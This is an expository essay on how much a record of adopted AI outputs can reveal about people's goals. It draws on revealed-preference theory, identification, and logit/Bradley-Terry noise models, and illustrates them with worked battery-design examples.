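# Identifying human goals from records of which AI outputs people adopted

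## What a record of adopted outputs contains

An adoption record logs which outputs an AI system offered people and which ones they adopted. A coding assistant produces such a record if it stores which suggestions programmers accepted, and a program that proposes molecules produces one if it stores which molecule chemists chose to synthesise. Both are *solvers*, systems that produce answers or designs in a single technical domain. A solver can work without any theory of the people who use it. But people choose for reasons, so the record contains some evidence of what they want, and the question is how much of that anyone could reconstruct from the record alone.

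Economists have worked on a version of this question since the 1930s. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the engineering version to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could work out the function it minimises. Computer scientists now use the term "inverse reinforcement learning" for the general task of inferring goals from behaviour.

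Someone who wants a more helpful solver would like the log to reveal a great deal about human goals, while someone who wants a system that doesn't model humans would like it to reveal little. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more work on advanced systems that contain no model of humans, partly because a design's looking good is better evidence that it is good when the system that made it didn't know what people approve of. They concede that even tasks that seem independent of humans reveal a little about them. For example, a transit network is for human riders, and an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it. An adoption record presumably reveals more than a task description, since every entry adds a human judgment of an output.

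### A battery example

Suppose a solver produces three battery cell designs, and an engineering team at a van maker adopts one of them for each project.

| Design | Energy density (Wh/kg) | Cost ($/kWh) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 120 | high |
| B | 240 | 80 | medium |
| C | 200 | 95 | low |

After a month the log might look like this.

| Entry | Time | Problem | Menu | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
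| 1 | 3 March, 10:12 | Delivery van, first layout | A, B, C | B |
| 2 | 9 March, 18:47 | Delivery van, second layout | A, B | B |
| 3 | 20 March, 09:30 | Delivery van, third layout | A, C | C |
| 4 | 2 April, 16:05 | Delivery van, fourth layout | B, C | B |

Each entry holds the problem, the *menu* (the options available at that choice), the design the team took, and the time. Many real logs contain less, because they omit the designs that people passed over.

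The log doesn't record the team's reasons for choosing B. B is the cheapest of the three, but nothing in the four rows ties the choice to the price. The log also omits the team's beliefs, so they may have distrusted the solver's toxicity figures or never looked at them. It stops at adoption and doesn't show whether the team built ten thousand packs from B or shelved it in May. If an engineer was also considering a catalogue cell from an outside supplier throughout, the log leaves out one of the team's options.

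Even the timestamp is of limited use, because it does not show how long the person had been working. Entry 2 was recorded at 18:47, late in the day, and tired people choose differently. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. To correct for that, an analyst would need the hours each radiologist had already worked. As far as Kleinberg and Mullainathan know, the builders of systems that automate medical judgments typically do not collect that number.

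Conversation logs are richer, but they leave much the same gap between what is recorded and what the user wants. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) infer users' preferences from the changes people request after an assistant's first answer. They treat satisfaction as existing in the user's judgment, where no algorithm can observe it directly. A follow-up message may express a lasting preference, but it may also just move the task along, change the topic or correct a fact.

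### Preferences, goals and policies

A *preference* is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. People disagree about whether having a preference is anything more than choosing. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. On that definition, the four rows above are the team's preferences among those menus, and there is nothing left to infer. The proposal was highly influential at the time, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed it.

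The main reason not to equate what people adopt with what they want is that people disown some of their own choices. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore use "preferences" for what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly distinguish what people want upon reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as approval given with limited information and time to think. Adoption, like such approval, is a stand-in for what people want upon reflection.

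A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. A *policy* specifies what a person would choose in every situation. Three designs allow only four menus with more than one option, and the log above covers all four. If the team is consistent, the log therefore contains its whole policy for A, B and C, but not its policy for designs that nobody has drawn yet.

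A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something a person wants because it leads to something else. Hardly anyone wants a cheap battery cell for its own sake. The team may want one so that the firm can sell cheaper vans, and the owners may want to sell vans for the profit, which they may want for some further reason we don't know. The log records only the goal of a cheap cell, not the goals it serves.

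### What unlimited data could settle

We can fail to learn something from data because we have too little of it or because it is the wrong kind. Econometricians use the concept of identification to separate these two problems. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) defines it roughly as follows. Let φ be everything we could learn from unlimited data of a given type, and let θ be what we want to know. Then θ is *identified* if, under a stated model of how the data arise, φ determines it uniquely. Two values of θ are *observationally equivalent* if the same φ fits both, which means that they predict exactly the same data. And θ is *partially identified* if φ rules out some values but leaves more than one.

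Identification comes before estimation, because no estimator can recover a value that the data do not determine. In Lewbel's historical example, Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More years of prices would only have made the estimate of that supply curve more precise. Another of Lewbel's examples fits the solver almost exactly. An experimenter who sets a temperature and measures an outcome can learn how the outcome depends on temperature only at temperatures the experiment can reach. Similarly, the solver can learn how adoption depends on the menu only for menus that can appear in the record.

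In the battery case, φ is what the team takes from every menu made up of A, B and C. Under the model, the team always takes the option with the highest utility. Two teams with different goals could have produced the log. A thrifty team wants only the cheapest cell. A subsidised team sells its vans under a scheme that excludes any cell above $100 per kWh, and among the eligible cells it wants the one that stores the most energy per kilogram. The thrifty team ranks B first at $80, then C at $95, then A at $120. The subsidised team ranks B first at 240 Wh/kg, then C at 200, and puts A last because the scheme excludes it. Both teams therefore take the same cell from every menu in the log and from any other menu of these three designs.

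The log rules out two possible goals. A team that cared only about density would have taken A in entry 1, and a team that cared only about toxicity would have taken C. The log therefore partially identifies the goal, and it fully identifies the ranking of A, B and C. Whether a log "identifies what people want" depends on whether θ stands for the goal or the ranking.

### The two-worlds bound

The difference between the thrifty team and the subsidised one matters once the solver has to choose what to develop next. Suppose it can develop one more design, either D, at $60 and 210 Wh/kg, or E, at $95 and 290 Wh/kg. The thrifty team wants D and the subsidised team wants E.

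Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a short proposition about two possible worlds that give an archive exactly the same probability distribution but call for different actions. They have personal archives such as diaries in mind, but the proof doesn't depend on that. Any procedure that uses only the archive has the same chance of producing each output in both worlds. In the battery case, it answers D, which is right in the thrifty world, with probability Q(D), and E, which is right in the subsidised world, with probability Q(E). Q(D) and Q(E) cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is ½ or less. However long the log is, the procedure therefore has at least a ½ chance of being wrong in at least one of the worlds.

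This is the extreme case of a standard tool in statistics, which Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, states in general form:

worst-case expected loss ≥ (Δ/2) × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the data distributions in the two worlds. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. For every action, the losses in the two worlds add up to at least Δ. If a wrong design has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, then Δ is 1, and setting TV to 0 gives the earlier ½.

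The formula also distinguishes a shortage of data from a failure of identification. Suppose one entry in a hundred, at random, offers the team just D and E, and all other menus contain only A, B and C. Only the entries with D and E can distinguish the two teams. The chance that none has occurred after n entries is 0.99ⁿ, and the bound is half of that, or about 0.18 after a hundred entries and 0.003 after five hundred. This is a shortage of data, which more entries can fix. If D and E never share a menu, identification fails and the bound stays at 0.5 however many entries there are.

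The result concerns the worse of two worlds, so an analyst who knows that nine in ten van makers are thrifty can still recommend D every time and be wrong in only a tenth of cases. But that accuracy comes from knowing about van makers, and the log adds nothing to it. The bound also matters only where the candidate goals call for different actions. A design F at $55 and 300 Wh/kg would suit both teams better than any other available design, so Δ in the formula would be zero and a solver that can find F would not need to know which team it is working for. Quite a lot of ordinary engineering progress probably suits teams with different goals in the same way.

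According to Alpay and Alpay, a reliable declaration of what the person prefers, an intervention, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible would break the tie. The first two require something other than more entries in the same log, such as asking the team for a declaration or intervening by putting D and E on the same menu.

### Prediction, ranking and goals

People tend to conflate three tasks when they speak of a system that "learns what users want": predicting which output people will adopt next, ranking the offered outputs by how much people want them, and identifying the goal behind that ranking.

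Prediction is the task that more data reliably helps with, and it is easy to score by holding back some entries and counting the correct predictions. A program fitted to the battery log would predict B whenever B is available and C otherwise, and it would be right every time for both the thrifty team and the subsidised one.

Ranking by what people want is already harder, because people do not always take what they want most. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner keeps a few small bags of crisps in the house so that they can have some without eating too many. The pantry, which predicts eating very well, gradually replaces them with large bags. The same article also describes an audit of Facebook, which found that the feed algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race or religion systematically lower, although users said they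 valued those posts about as much as posts by other friends. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that people choose friends deliberately but scroll automatically.

It is unclear how far this carries over to an engineering team. Picking a battery cell is much more deliberate than scrolling, so the gap between taking and wanting is probably smaller, though it need not be zero. People click on search results near the top of the page even when a lower one answers their query better, and engineers may well treat a list of designs the same way. If the solver always puts B at the top, no one can tell from a log that omits the display order how much of B's success is due to its position. Researchers measured this effect for search engines with eye-tracking studies, and ranking algorithms improved when they accounted for it, even though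 no one had worked out the rest of how searchers think.

So a method can rank outputs well without identifying the user's goal. Wang and colleagues' method averages, over many conversations, how a model's internal state shifts when a user asks for changes, and then adds that average shift when the model answers the same user's next question. With 40 simulated users and a language model as judge, the best configuration raised the answers' Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise comparisons, from 1364 to 1605 on the smaller of two models. Averaging removes what varies between conversations and keeps what recurs, whether that comes from a wish or a standing constraint. Applied to the battery team, a method like this would steer the model towards cheap cells whether the team wanted them for their own sake or only to keep its subsidy.

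Prediction and ranking both work without knowing the goal, so the main reason to identify it is that circumstances change. If the subsidy scheme ends, the subsidised team switches to A, the densest cell, and the thrifty team stays with B. The program with the perfect score still predicts B for both. Cao and colleagues draw on the economist Robert Lucas's critique of models fitted to past behaviour. They argue that a reward function that reproduces what people do now is enough to imitate them in the present environment, but predicting their actions in a changed one may require knowing the specific rewards they actually face.

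Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare inferring mental states from behaviour to using sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that knowledge, the crew could not work out the distance however many echoes they recorded. Similarly, we need an account of how wants lead to choices before better predictions of behaviour can give us a clearer view of the mental state behind it.

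Even a complete log would not remove the need for such an account. A record of the team's choices in every possible situation would distinguish the thrifty team from the subsidised one, because they differ in what they would do with D and E. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a perfectly known policy is compatible with every possible reward function unless we assume something about how the person turns goals into choices.

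## What consistent choices reveal

The simplest assumption about how people turn goals into choices is that they do it perfectly. Each person has a fixed ranking of the options and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. Economists have studied the consequences of this assumption for almost ninety years, under the name of revealed-preference theory. Goals are easiest to infer from an adoption record when the assumption holds, but even then the record supports only fairly limited conclusions.

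### From Samuelson to Afriat

In the 1930s most economists thought nobody could measure utility. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson tried in his 1938 paper to do without utility by deriving economists' claims about demand from observable choices alone.

Samuelson started from what shoppers buy. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more reveals a preference for the bundle they bought. Under the *weak axiom* of revealed preference, a shopper who buys x when y is affordable doesn't later buy y when x is affordable. But the weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, so a shopper could satisfy it while preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced the *strong axiom*, which rules out such cycles of any length. He showed that it captures everything that maximising a utility function implies for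 demand.

In 1967, Sydney Afriat studied the finite lists of purchases that economists have to work with. Hal Varian restated Afriat's consistency condition in 1982 as the *generalised axiom*, which allows for ties. A purchase reveals a strict preference over any bundle that would have cost less, but only a weak preference over one that would have cost the same. The generalised axiom permits a loop of weak preferences and rules out any loop that contains a strict one.

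Some further assumption is necessary, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles fits any list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, make this point before they state Afriat's theorem, which gets around it by assuming, roughly, that shoppers could always be a little better off. Under that assumption, a list of purchases fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies the generalised axiom. An equivalent condition is that we can find a number u(t) and a positive number λ(t) for each purchase t, such that for every two purchases s and t:

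u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t)

Here u(t) is the utility of the bundle bought at time t, and λ(t) is the utility of an extra dollar at that time. If bundle s would have cost more than bundle t at time t, it can be better by at most the value of the extra money. If it would have cost less, it must be worse by at least the value of the saving. A computer can use linear programming to search for values of u and λ that meet these conditions, so the test is practical for long lists of purchases.

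Suppose a workshop buys one battery cell and four cooling plates in May, when cells cost $10 and plates cost $20. In June the prices swap, and it buys four cells and one plate. It spends $90 each month, but could have bought the other month's bundle for $60. The inequalities require the utility of June's bundle to be at least 30 × λ(May) lower than that of May's, and the utility of May's bundle to be at least 30 × λ(June) lower than that of June's. No positive values of λ(May) and λ(June) satisfy both, so no utility function of the required kind fits the two purchases.

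When the numbers do exist, Afriat's method builds a utility function from them. The function is continuous, rises with the quantity of every good, and is concave, which roughly means that each additional unit adds less than the one before. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls it remarkable that such a weak condition guarantees these properties. Because of this guarantee, no finite list of purchases could show that such a shopper's utility isn't concave. The fitted function has diminishing returns because of how Afriat's method constructs it, and the shopper's actual utility may not have them.

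### Menus instead of budgets

A team that chooses between a solver's designs picks one from a short list rather than dividing a budget between quantities of A and B, and "more is better" has no obvious meaning for a list of three different cells. The version with prices can also give the wrong answer when goods come in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues report a 2013 result by Polisson and Quah that even a perfect maximiser may then violate the generalised axiom. The usual reasoning is that a shopper who passes up a cheaper bundle must strictly prefer the more expensive one, because the cheaper one would have left money to spend. If that money can't buy anything, the shopper may have been indifferent.

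Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, describe another branch of the theory, in which Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Amartya Sen (1971) replaced budgets with finite sets of options. Marcel Richter (1966) and Bengt Hansson (1968) dropped the restrictions on which sets the theory covers. Their version suits an adoption record best, because the menus a solver shows depend on its problems. Cosaert and Demuynck, in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets*, adapted the test to finite sets of options, which they note are common in experiments and in ordinary life.

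For menus, x *beats* y if someone takes x when y is also on the menu. Under the weak axiom, no two options beat each other, and under the strong axiom, no chain of wins leads from an option back to itself. The generalised axiom can't rule out any pattern of choices here, because a bare menu has no equivalent of a strictly lower price. Every choice might have been a tie, so any log is consistent with a team that doesn't care which cell it gets. Anyone who uses the menu version therefore has to assume that people strictly prefer what they take to what they leave.

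Given that assumption, every finite log that satisfies the strong axiom fits at least one complete ranking. The axiom rules out loops, so at least one option is unbeaten. We can build a ranking by putting that option at the top, deleting it, and repeating with the options that remain.

Suppose a drone maker uses the same solver as the van maker. In one log entry the drone maker chooses A over B, and in another it chooses B over C. If we assume its choices are consistent, we can infer that it prefers A to C, even though the solver has never offered the two together. In a long log, this assumption can reveal many preferences that no single entry records.

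Now suppose that in June the solver offers A and C, and the drone maker takes C. No utility numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so no fixed ranking fits the log. The choices don't violate the weak axiom, because each pair has appeared only once. They would have violated it if the solver had also offered all three designs at once, because the team would have had to take a design over one that beats it in a pair.

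We can't tell from the log which of the three entries is the odd one out. If we delete any one of them, the other two fit a ranking, but a different ranking each time. The drone maker may have made a mistake in June, a different engineer may have been choosing, or an airport may have banned highly toxic cells in May.

A careful chooser can also have preferences that form a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives George Schumm's example of a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the boxes equally attractive in the other two colours. The classic argument against such preferences is the money pump. If the buyer would pay ten cents for each swap to a preferred box, a dealer can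 keep offering swaps until the buyer has the original box back and is thirty cents poorer. This gives people a reason to get rid of their loops, but it doesn't show that they have. An engineering team that ignores small differences in cost, density and toxicity could easily form the same kind of loop.

### An order without amounts

At best, then, a consistent log yields an order over the outputs that the solver has offered. The utility numbers that represent this order are largely arbitrary. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) notes that any transformation of Afriat's utility function that keeps the order of its values fits the data equally well. If the drone maker ranks A above B and B above C, we can give A, B and C the utilities 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1.

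The order of the drone maker's preferences doesn't show whether the drone maker sees A as slightly better than B or far better, which would matter to someone deciding whether to spend a year making A easier to produce. It also doesn't show whether the drone maker would prefer B for certain or an even chance of A or C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices between gambles like this to put utility on a measurable scale in 1944. Menus that include such gambles can reveal relative strengths of preference, but solvers rarely offer them.

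The order also doesn't show the reasons behind it. The thrifty van maker and the subsidised one both rank B above C and C above A, so a perfectly consistent log doesn't distinguish them any better than a messy one.

### How many choices a ranking takes

A handful of entries is enough to rank three designs, but the number of possible rankings grows quickly as designs are added. Ten designs form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2) and have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. Each choice between two designs has two possible outcomes, so 21 choices can distinguish at most 2²¹ rankings, or about 2.1 million. Distinguishing all the rankings therefore takes at least 22 choices, which allow for up to 2²², or about 4.2 million.

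A sorting method called merge insertion can rank the ten designs with 22 pairwise choices, but it picks each pair based on the earlier answers. Larger menus require even fewer choices. If the solver offers all ten designs, then the nine that the team didn't take, then the remaining eight, and so on, it has the full ranking after nine choices. Both procedures require someone to choose the menus in order to learn the ranking. An ordinary solver offers whatever scores best on the problem, and probably shows its weaker designs rarely or never.

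Often nobody needs the full ranking. The solver's developers may only want to know which design a team likes best, or whether it ranks the toxic one last. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, defines a *type* as a group of rankings that the questioner doesn't want to tell apart, and works out which divisions into types some set of menus can reveal without revealing anything more. For three designs, one menu with all three reveals the favourite and nothing else.

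No set of menus reveals only whether A comes last. To tell the ranking B, A, C from B, C, A, the solver has to offer A and C as a pair. But that pair also separates A, C, B from C, A, B, and A isn't last in either. Kumar proves that if some set of menus reveals a particular division of the rankings and nothing more, then one such set is the smallest and all the others contain it.

One reason to avoid surplus information is the chooser's privacy. Someone who only wants to learn from a log won't mind the surplus, and will find a theorem by Healy and Leo (2026), which Kumar summarises, more useful. It concerns pairs of rankings that belong to different types and differ only in the order of two neighbouring designs. The menus identify the type if and only if, for every such pair, at least one menu would lead to different choices. For example, offering A against B and A against C is enough to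 find out whether A comes last among three designs.

By the same theorem, if the solver has to fix its menus in advance, it needs to include all 45 pairs to identify a full ranking of ten designs. Two rankings that differ only in the order of their last two designs lead to the same choice from every menu except the one that contains just those two. Any two designs could come last, so no number of larger menus can replace any of the pairs.

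Many real logs also include the option of adopting nothing, and Kumar shows what menus can reveal in this case. One menu with every design and that option reveals the team's favourite, if the team finds any design acceptable. Offering each design on its own, to take or leave, reveals all the acceptable designs but not how the team ranks them. If the rule for the shortlist has to treat all designs alike, the favourite and the full set of acceptable designs are the only two kinds of shortlist that menus can reveal without also revealing something else. For instance, menus that reveal a team's best three of ten designs always reveal more than that.

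A coding assistant that shows one suggestion at a time creates a take-or-leave log. Even if the programmer is perfectly consistent, we can infer only that they preferred each suggestion they accepted to going without it, and preferred going without each one they declined. However long the log gets, we can't use it to rank the accepted suggestions against each other.

### When menus never overlap

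If someone chooses A over B and B over C, we can infer that they prefer A to C because B appears on both menus. But in many logs, hardly any output appears twice. A coding assistant writes a new suggestion for each gap in a program, and a solver that designs cells for a particular van may never propose the same cell again.

If a log has 100 menus of three designs each, and no design appears on more than one menu, all 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets of choices satisfy the strong axiom. Only a loop violates the axiom, and each design in a loop beats one design and loses to another, so it must have been on at least two menus. A team that chose by rolling dice would therefore pass the test as surely as a team with firm preferences. If the log instead covers all 45 pairs of ten designs, only 3,628,800 of the 2⁴⁵ possible sets of choices are consistent, so a dice-rolling team has about one chance in ten million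 of passing. A report that "users chose consistently" therefore means very little unless it also states how much the menus overlapped.

Without overlap between menus, the choices don't show how the winning designs compare. *Revealed Price Preference* points out that if purchase data don't rank one bundle above another, some preference that fits all the data ranks the other bundle higher. The same is true of choices from menus, including for every design the solver hasn't offered yet. The van maker's log completely fixes the order B, C, A, but a consistent team could still put the new design D in any of four places in that order.

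Economists usually get past this point by adding assumptions. Beck quotes Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's description of the practice, in which the economist picks a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, fits the parameters to choices from recorded menus, and uses the fitted function to predict choices from other menus. For battery cells, the family might contain every function that subtracts a fixed amount for each dollar of cost and adds a fixed amount for each unit of energy density.

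If the van maker's goal belongs to that family, we can infer from its log that it ranks D first. The team chose C over A, so saving $25 per kWh mattered more to it than 100 Wh/kg. The $20 that D saves compared with B must then outweigh the 30 Wh/kg that D gives up. But the subsidised team, whose goal lies outside the family, ranks D second, behind B. The prediction about D depends on both the log and the choice of family, and we can't tell from the log that the family is wrong.

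Weaker assumptions can be enough if someone also chooses which options to offer. *Recovering utility* (2023) studies options whose payoffs depend on chance and on how uncertain events turn out. It assumes that the person's preference is continuous, so that tiny changes to two options don't abruptly reverse a clear preference between them, and that the person never ranks an option below one with clearly worse payoffs. Under these assumptions, there is a sequence of growing finite experiments in which any preferences that satisfy the assumptions and fit the choices converge to the person's true preference.

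This theorem is encouraging because it needs no particular formula for utility. But payoffs have a natural measure of closeness and direction of improvement. Battery cells have these to some extent, but code and proofs have them much less. The theorem also depends on a suitable sequence of experiments, and the menus in an ordinary log weren't designed to provide one.

### Does choice reveal preference at all?

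The theory so far assumes that a ranking of what people take is a ranking of what they want, and that anyone can check a log for consistency by looking only at the choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the second assumption is confused, and that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

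In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. This violates the weak axiom, because the guest's choice between taking an apple and taking nothing reverses when a second apple is added. Yet the guest is behaving sensibly and just doesn't want to take the last apple.

In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person stays at home, because the offer of cocaine has changed their view of the acquaintance. This case probably matters more for solvers. If a solver adds a design that would plainly catch fire, a team may doubt the solver's figures for the other designs and go back to the cell it already knows. The team's choices would then look inconsistent in the log, although its goals never changed.

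Bossert and Suzumura think the theory can account for the guest who declined the apple. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu and compare what the person took only with the options the norm allowed. The guest then passes the test, because taking nothing from a menu with one forbidden apple reveals no dislike of apples. But the list of forbidden options has to come from outside the log. If analysts could write it after seeing the choices, they could label every declined option forbidden, and any log would pass.

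A common reply to examples like the tea is that the consistency conditions apply only when changing the menu doesn't change what the chooser knows about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mention this reply but question whether anyone can identify those cases without relying on conditions of the same kind.

Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, objects on different grounds, arguing that preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado. Anyone who inferred that she likes wasabi would predict her next meal badly. Similarly, a team that chooses C over B may care about toxicity, or it may wrongly believe that B costs $110. Formal models can represent such beliefs, but the choices alone don't reveal them.

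Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend the opposite position, that economic models are only about choices and so evidence about mental states can neither support nor refute them. Hausman replies that this misdescribes what economists do, and *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal. Someone who only wants to predict adoptions loses little by accepting Gul and Pesendorfer's position. It can still distinguish the thrifty team from the subsidised one, since they would choose differently between D and E, but it can't account for a team that took a cell it didn't want.

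The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. He rejects both the view that preferences are patterns of behaviour and the view that they are mental states, arguing that neither fits what choice theorists and behavioural economists do. On his account, an engineering team could have preferences without having a mind of its own.

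Some philosophers defend the view that preferring is just choosing. Critics object that, on this view, "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that such explanations work by unifying many choices and don't have to identify a cause.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know some of what people believe, but only to describe the options. The description has to match the chooser's beliefs and include any perceived feature that would change the choice. On this view, Sam chose "a spoonful of what she took for avocado", and we can still define preference by choice. Beck objects that the features that would change someone's choice are the ones their preferences respond to, so Thoma's rule still relies on preferences without calling them that.

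Whoever is right about that, the rule requires more information than an adoption record contains. Beck discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An economist who had watched her only on ordinary days would conclude that she always prefers coffee, and this conclusion would fit the data perfectly. To describe her options correctly, the economist would have to know that meetings matter to her, which can't be learned from the recorded choices.

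## Noise in one person and disagreement between people

Suppose the solver offers a drone maker designs A and B a hundred times, and the drone maker takes A 73 times and B 27. No fixed, strict ranking fits this log, because the drone maker would have taken the higher-ranked design every time. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites extensive evidence that people who face the same options repeatedly often make different choices.

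Economists usually respond by adding a random component to each option's utility and assuming that the chooser takes the option with the highest total on each occasion. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) describes two ways to read this *random utility* model. One person's preferences may vary with something the observer can't see, such as a deadline, or the log may mix several people whose preferences differ. The mathematics is the same either way, so 73 As and 27 Bs could come from one team whose choices vary or from a hundred firms, 73 of which always want A.

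### One person and a standard noise model

The usual assumption about a single person is that they are *Boltzmann-rational*. They choose better options more often, and the odds grow exponentially with the difference in utility. From a menu of A and B, the probability that they take A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

Here β is the noise parameter, though a higher β means less noise. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows their choices approach those of the perfectly consistent chooser in revealed-preference theory. When there are more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to exp(β × u).

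Economists call this logit choice, and machine-learning researchers call the two-option version the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers of language models use it. The developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, so that the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that this method can determine only the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

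The formula also multiplies the utility gap by the noise parameter β, and only the product can be estimated from the data. A person who takes A 73% of the time has a product of 1, which may come from a utility gap of 1 and a β of 1, or from a gap of 0.1 and a β of 10. Someone with the first pair of values cares ten times as much about the difference as someone with the second, but chooses far more carelessly. More entries narrow the 95% confidence interval for the product, from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 after a hundred entries to 0.95 to 1.04 after ten thousand, but no number of entries separates the two factors.

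Within one person's log, if β is the same for every menu, it scales all the gaps equally and leaves their ratios unchanged. Suppose the drone maker takes A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. Then β times the gap is about 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second, so the step from C up to B is about three times as large as the step from B up to A. If the team were perfectly consistent, its choices would reveal only the order. The formula also predicts choices from a menu that the solver hasn't offered yet. For A and C, β times the gap should be about 4, so the team should take A about 98% of the time. If it takes A only 80% of the time when offered that menu, something in the model is wrong.

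A little inconsistency in choices makes a log more informative, provided that the inconsistency has the right form. If people choose one option 100% of the time, the log doesn't show how strongly they prefer it.

The formula is known to fail on menus that contain near-copies. Turansick (2021) lists this among the model's documented shortcomings as the red bus/blue bus problem, which Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose a team takes A and B equally often, and the solver adds a third cell that is just B with a different label. The formula then gives each of the three a probability of one third, but a team that doesn't care about labels would presumably still take A half the time. A solver that produces many variants of one design will often create such menus, and a later section covers the effects of fitting the wrong noise model to them.

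### Noise of unknown shape

All of this relies on the noise having a particular shape. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if we assume only that the noise averages out to zero, we can't infer from choice rates even which of any two options a person prefers. They describe this result as well known to specialists but seldom stated.

Suppose a team adopts B over A in 60 of 100 entries. B seems better to the team by 1 unit of utility in those 60 entries, and A seems better by 2 units in the other 40. On average, A seems better by (40 × 2 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 0.2 units, although the team adopts B more often. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the team prefers B.

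Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The utility of an amount x is x^α, where α reflects the person's appetite for risk and is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4. The person gambles whenever α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. The gamble's utility is at most 0.83 lower than the sure payoff's when α is below 1, but can be as much as 2.31 higher when α is above 1. On average, the gamble's utility is about 0.05 higher, even though the person usually chooses the sure payoff.

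This example is less decisive than it looks, because the result depends on how each day's utilities are scaled. The formula x^α gives the sure payoff a utility of 1 every day. If we instead give winning 20 a utility of 1 every day, the person makes the same choices, but the safe option now has the higher average utility, by about 0.05. Looking for the average makes sense if the noise comes from misjudging a stable utility. But if the person's tastes really change from day to day, there may be no average preference to find until someone decides how to compare the days.

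Response times can help with the first kind of noise. Psychologists have found that people generally decide faster when the difference between the options is large, even in judgments as simple as which of two numbers is bigger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that each choice is faster the larger the utility gap seems at that moment, without assuming how much faster. If the 40 choices of A came from unusually large gaps, they should have been unusually quick.

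Their main theorem turns this into a test. If the person chose B at least as often as A within every cut-off time, B has at least as high an average utility as A, whatever the shape of the noise. For example, suppose the person chose B 60 times and A 40 times. If 12 of the B choices and 8 of the A choices took less than five seconds, and B also leads at every other cut-off, we can infer a preference for B from the log. If instead 5 of the B choices and 20 of the A choices took less than five seconds, the condition fails and we can't conclude anything from the majority for B.

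Under the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times can rank two options that were never offered together. Someone who is slow to choose Z over X but quick to choose Z over Y probably finds X closer to Z than Y is, and so prefers X to Y. If someone chooses Z with probability p, the correct measure of slowness is the (1 − p)/p quantile of their response times when they chose Z, rather than the mean or median. For p = 80%, this is the 25th percentile.

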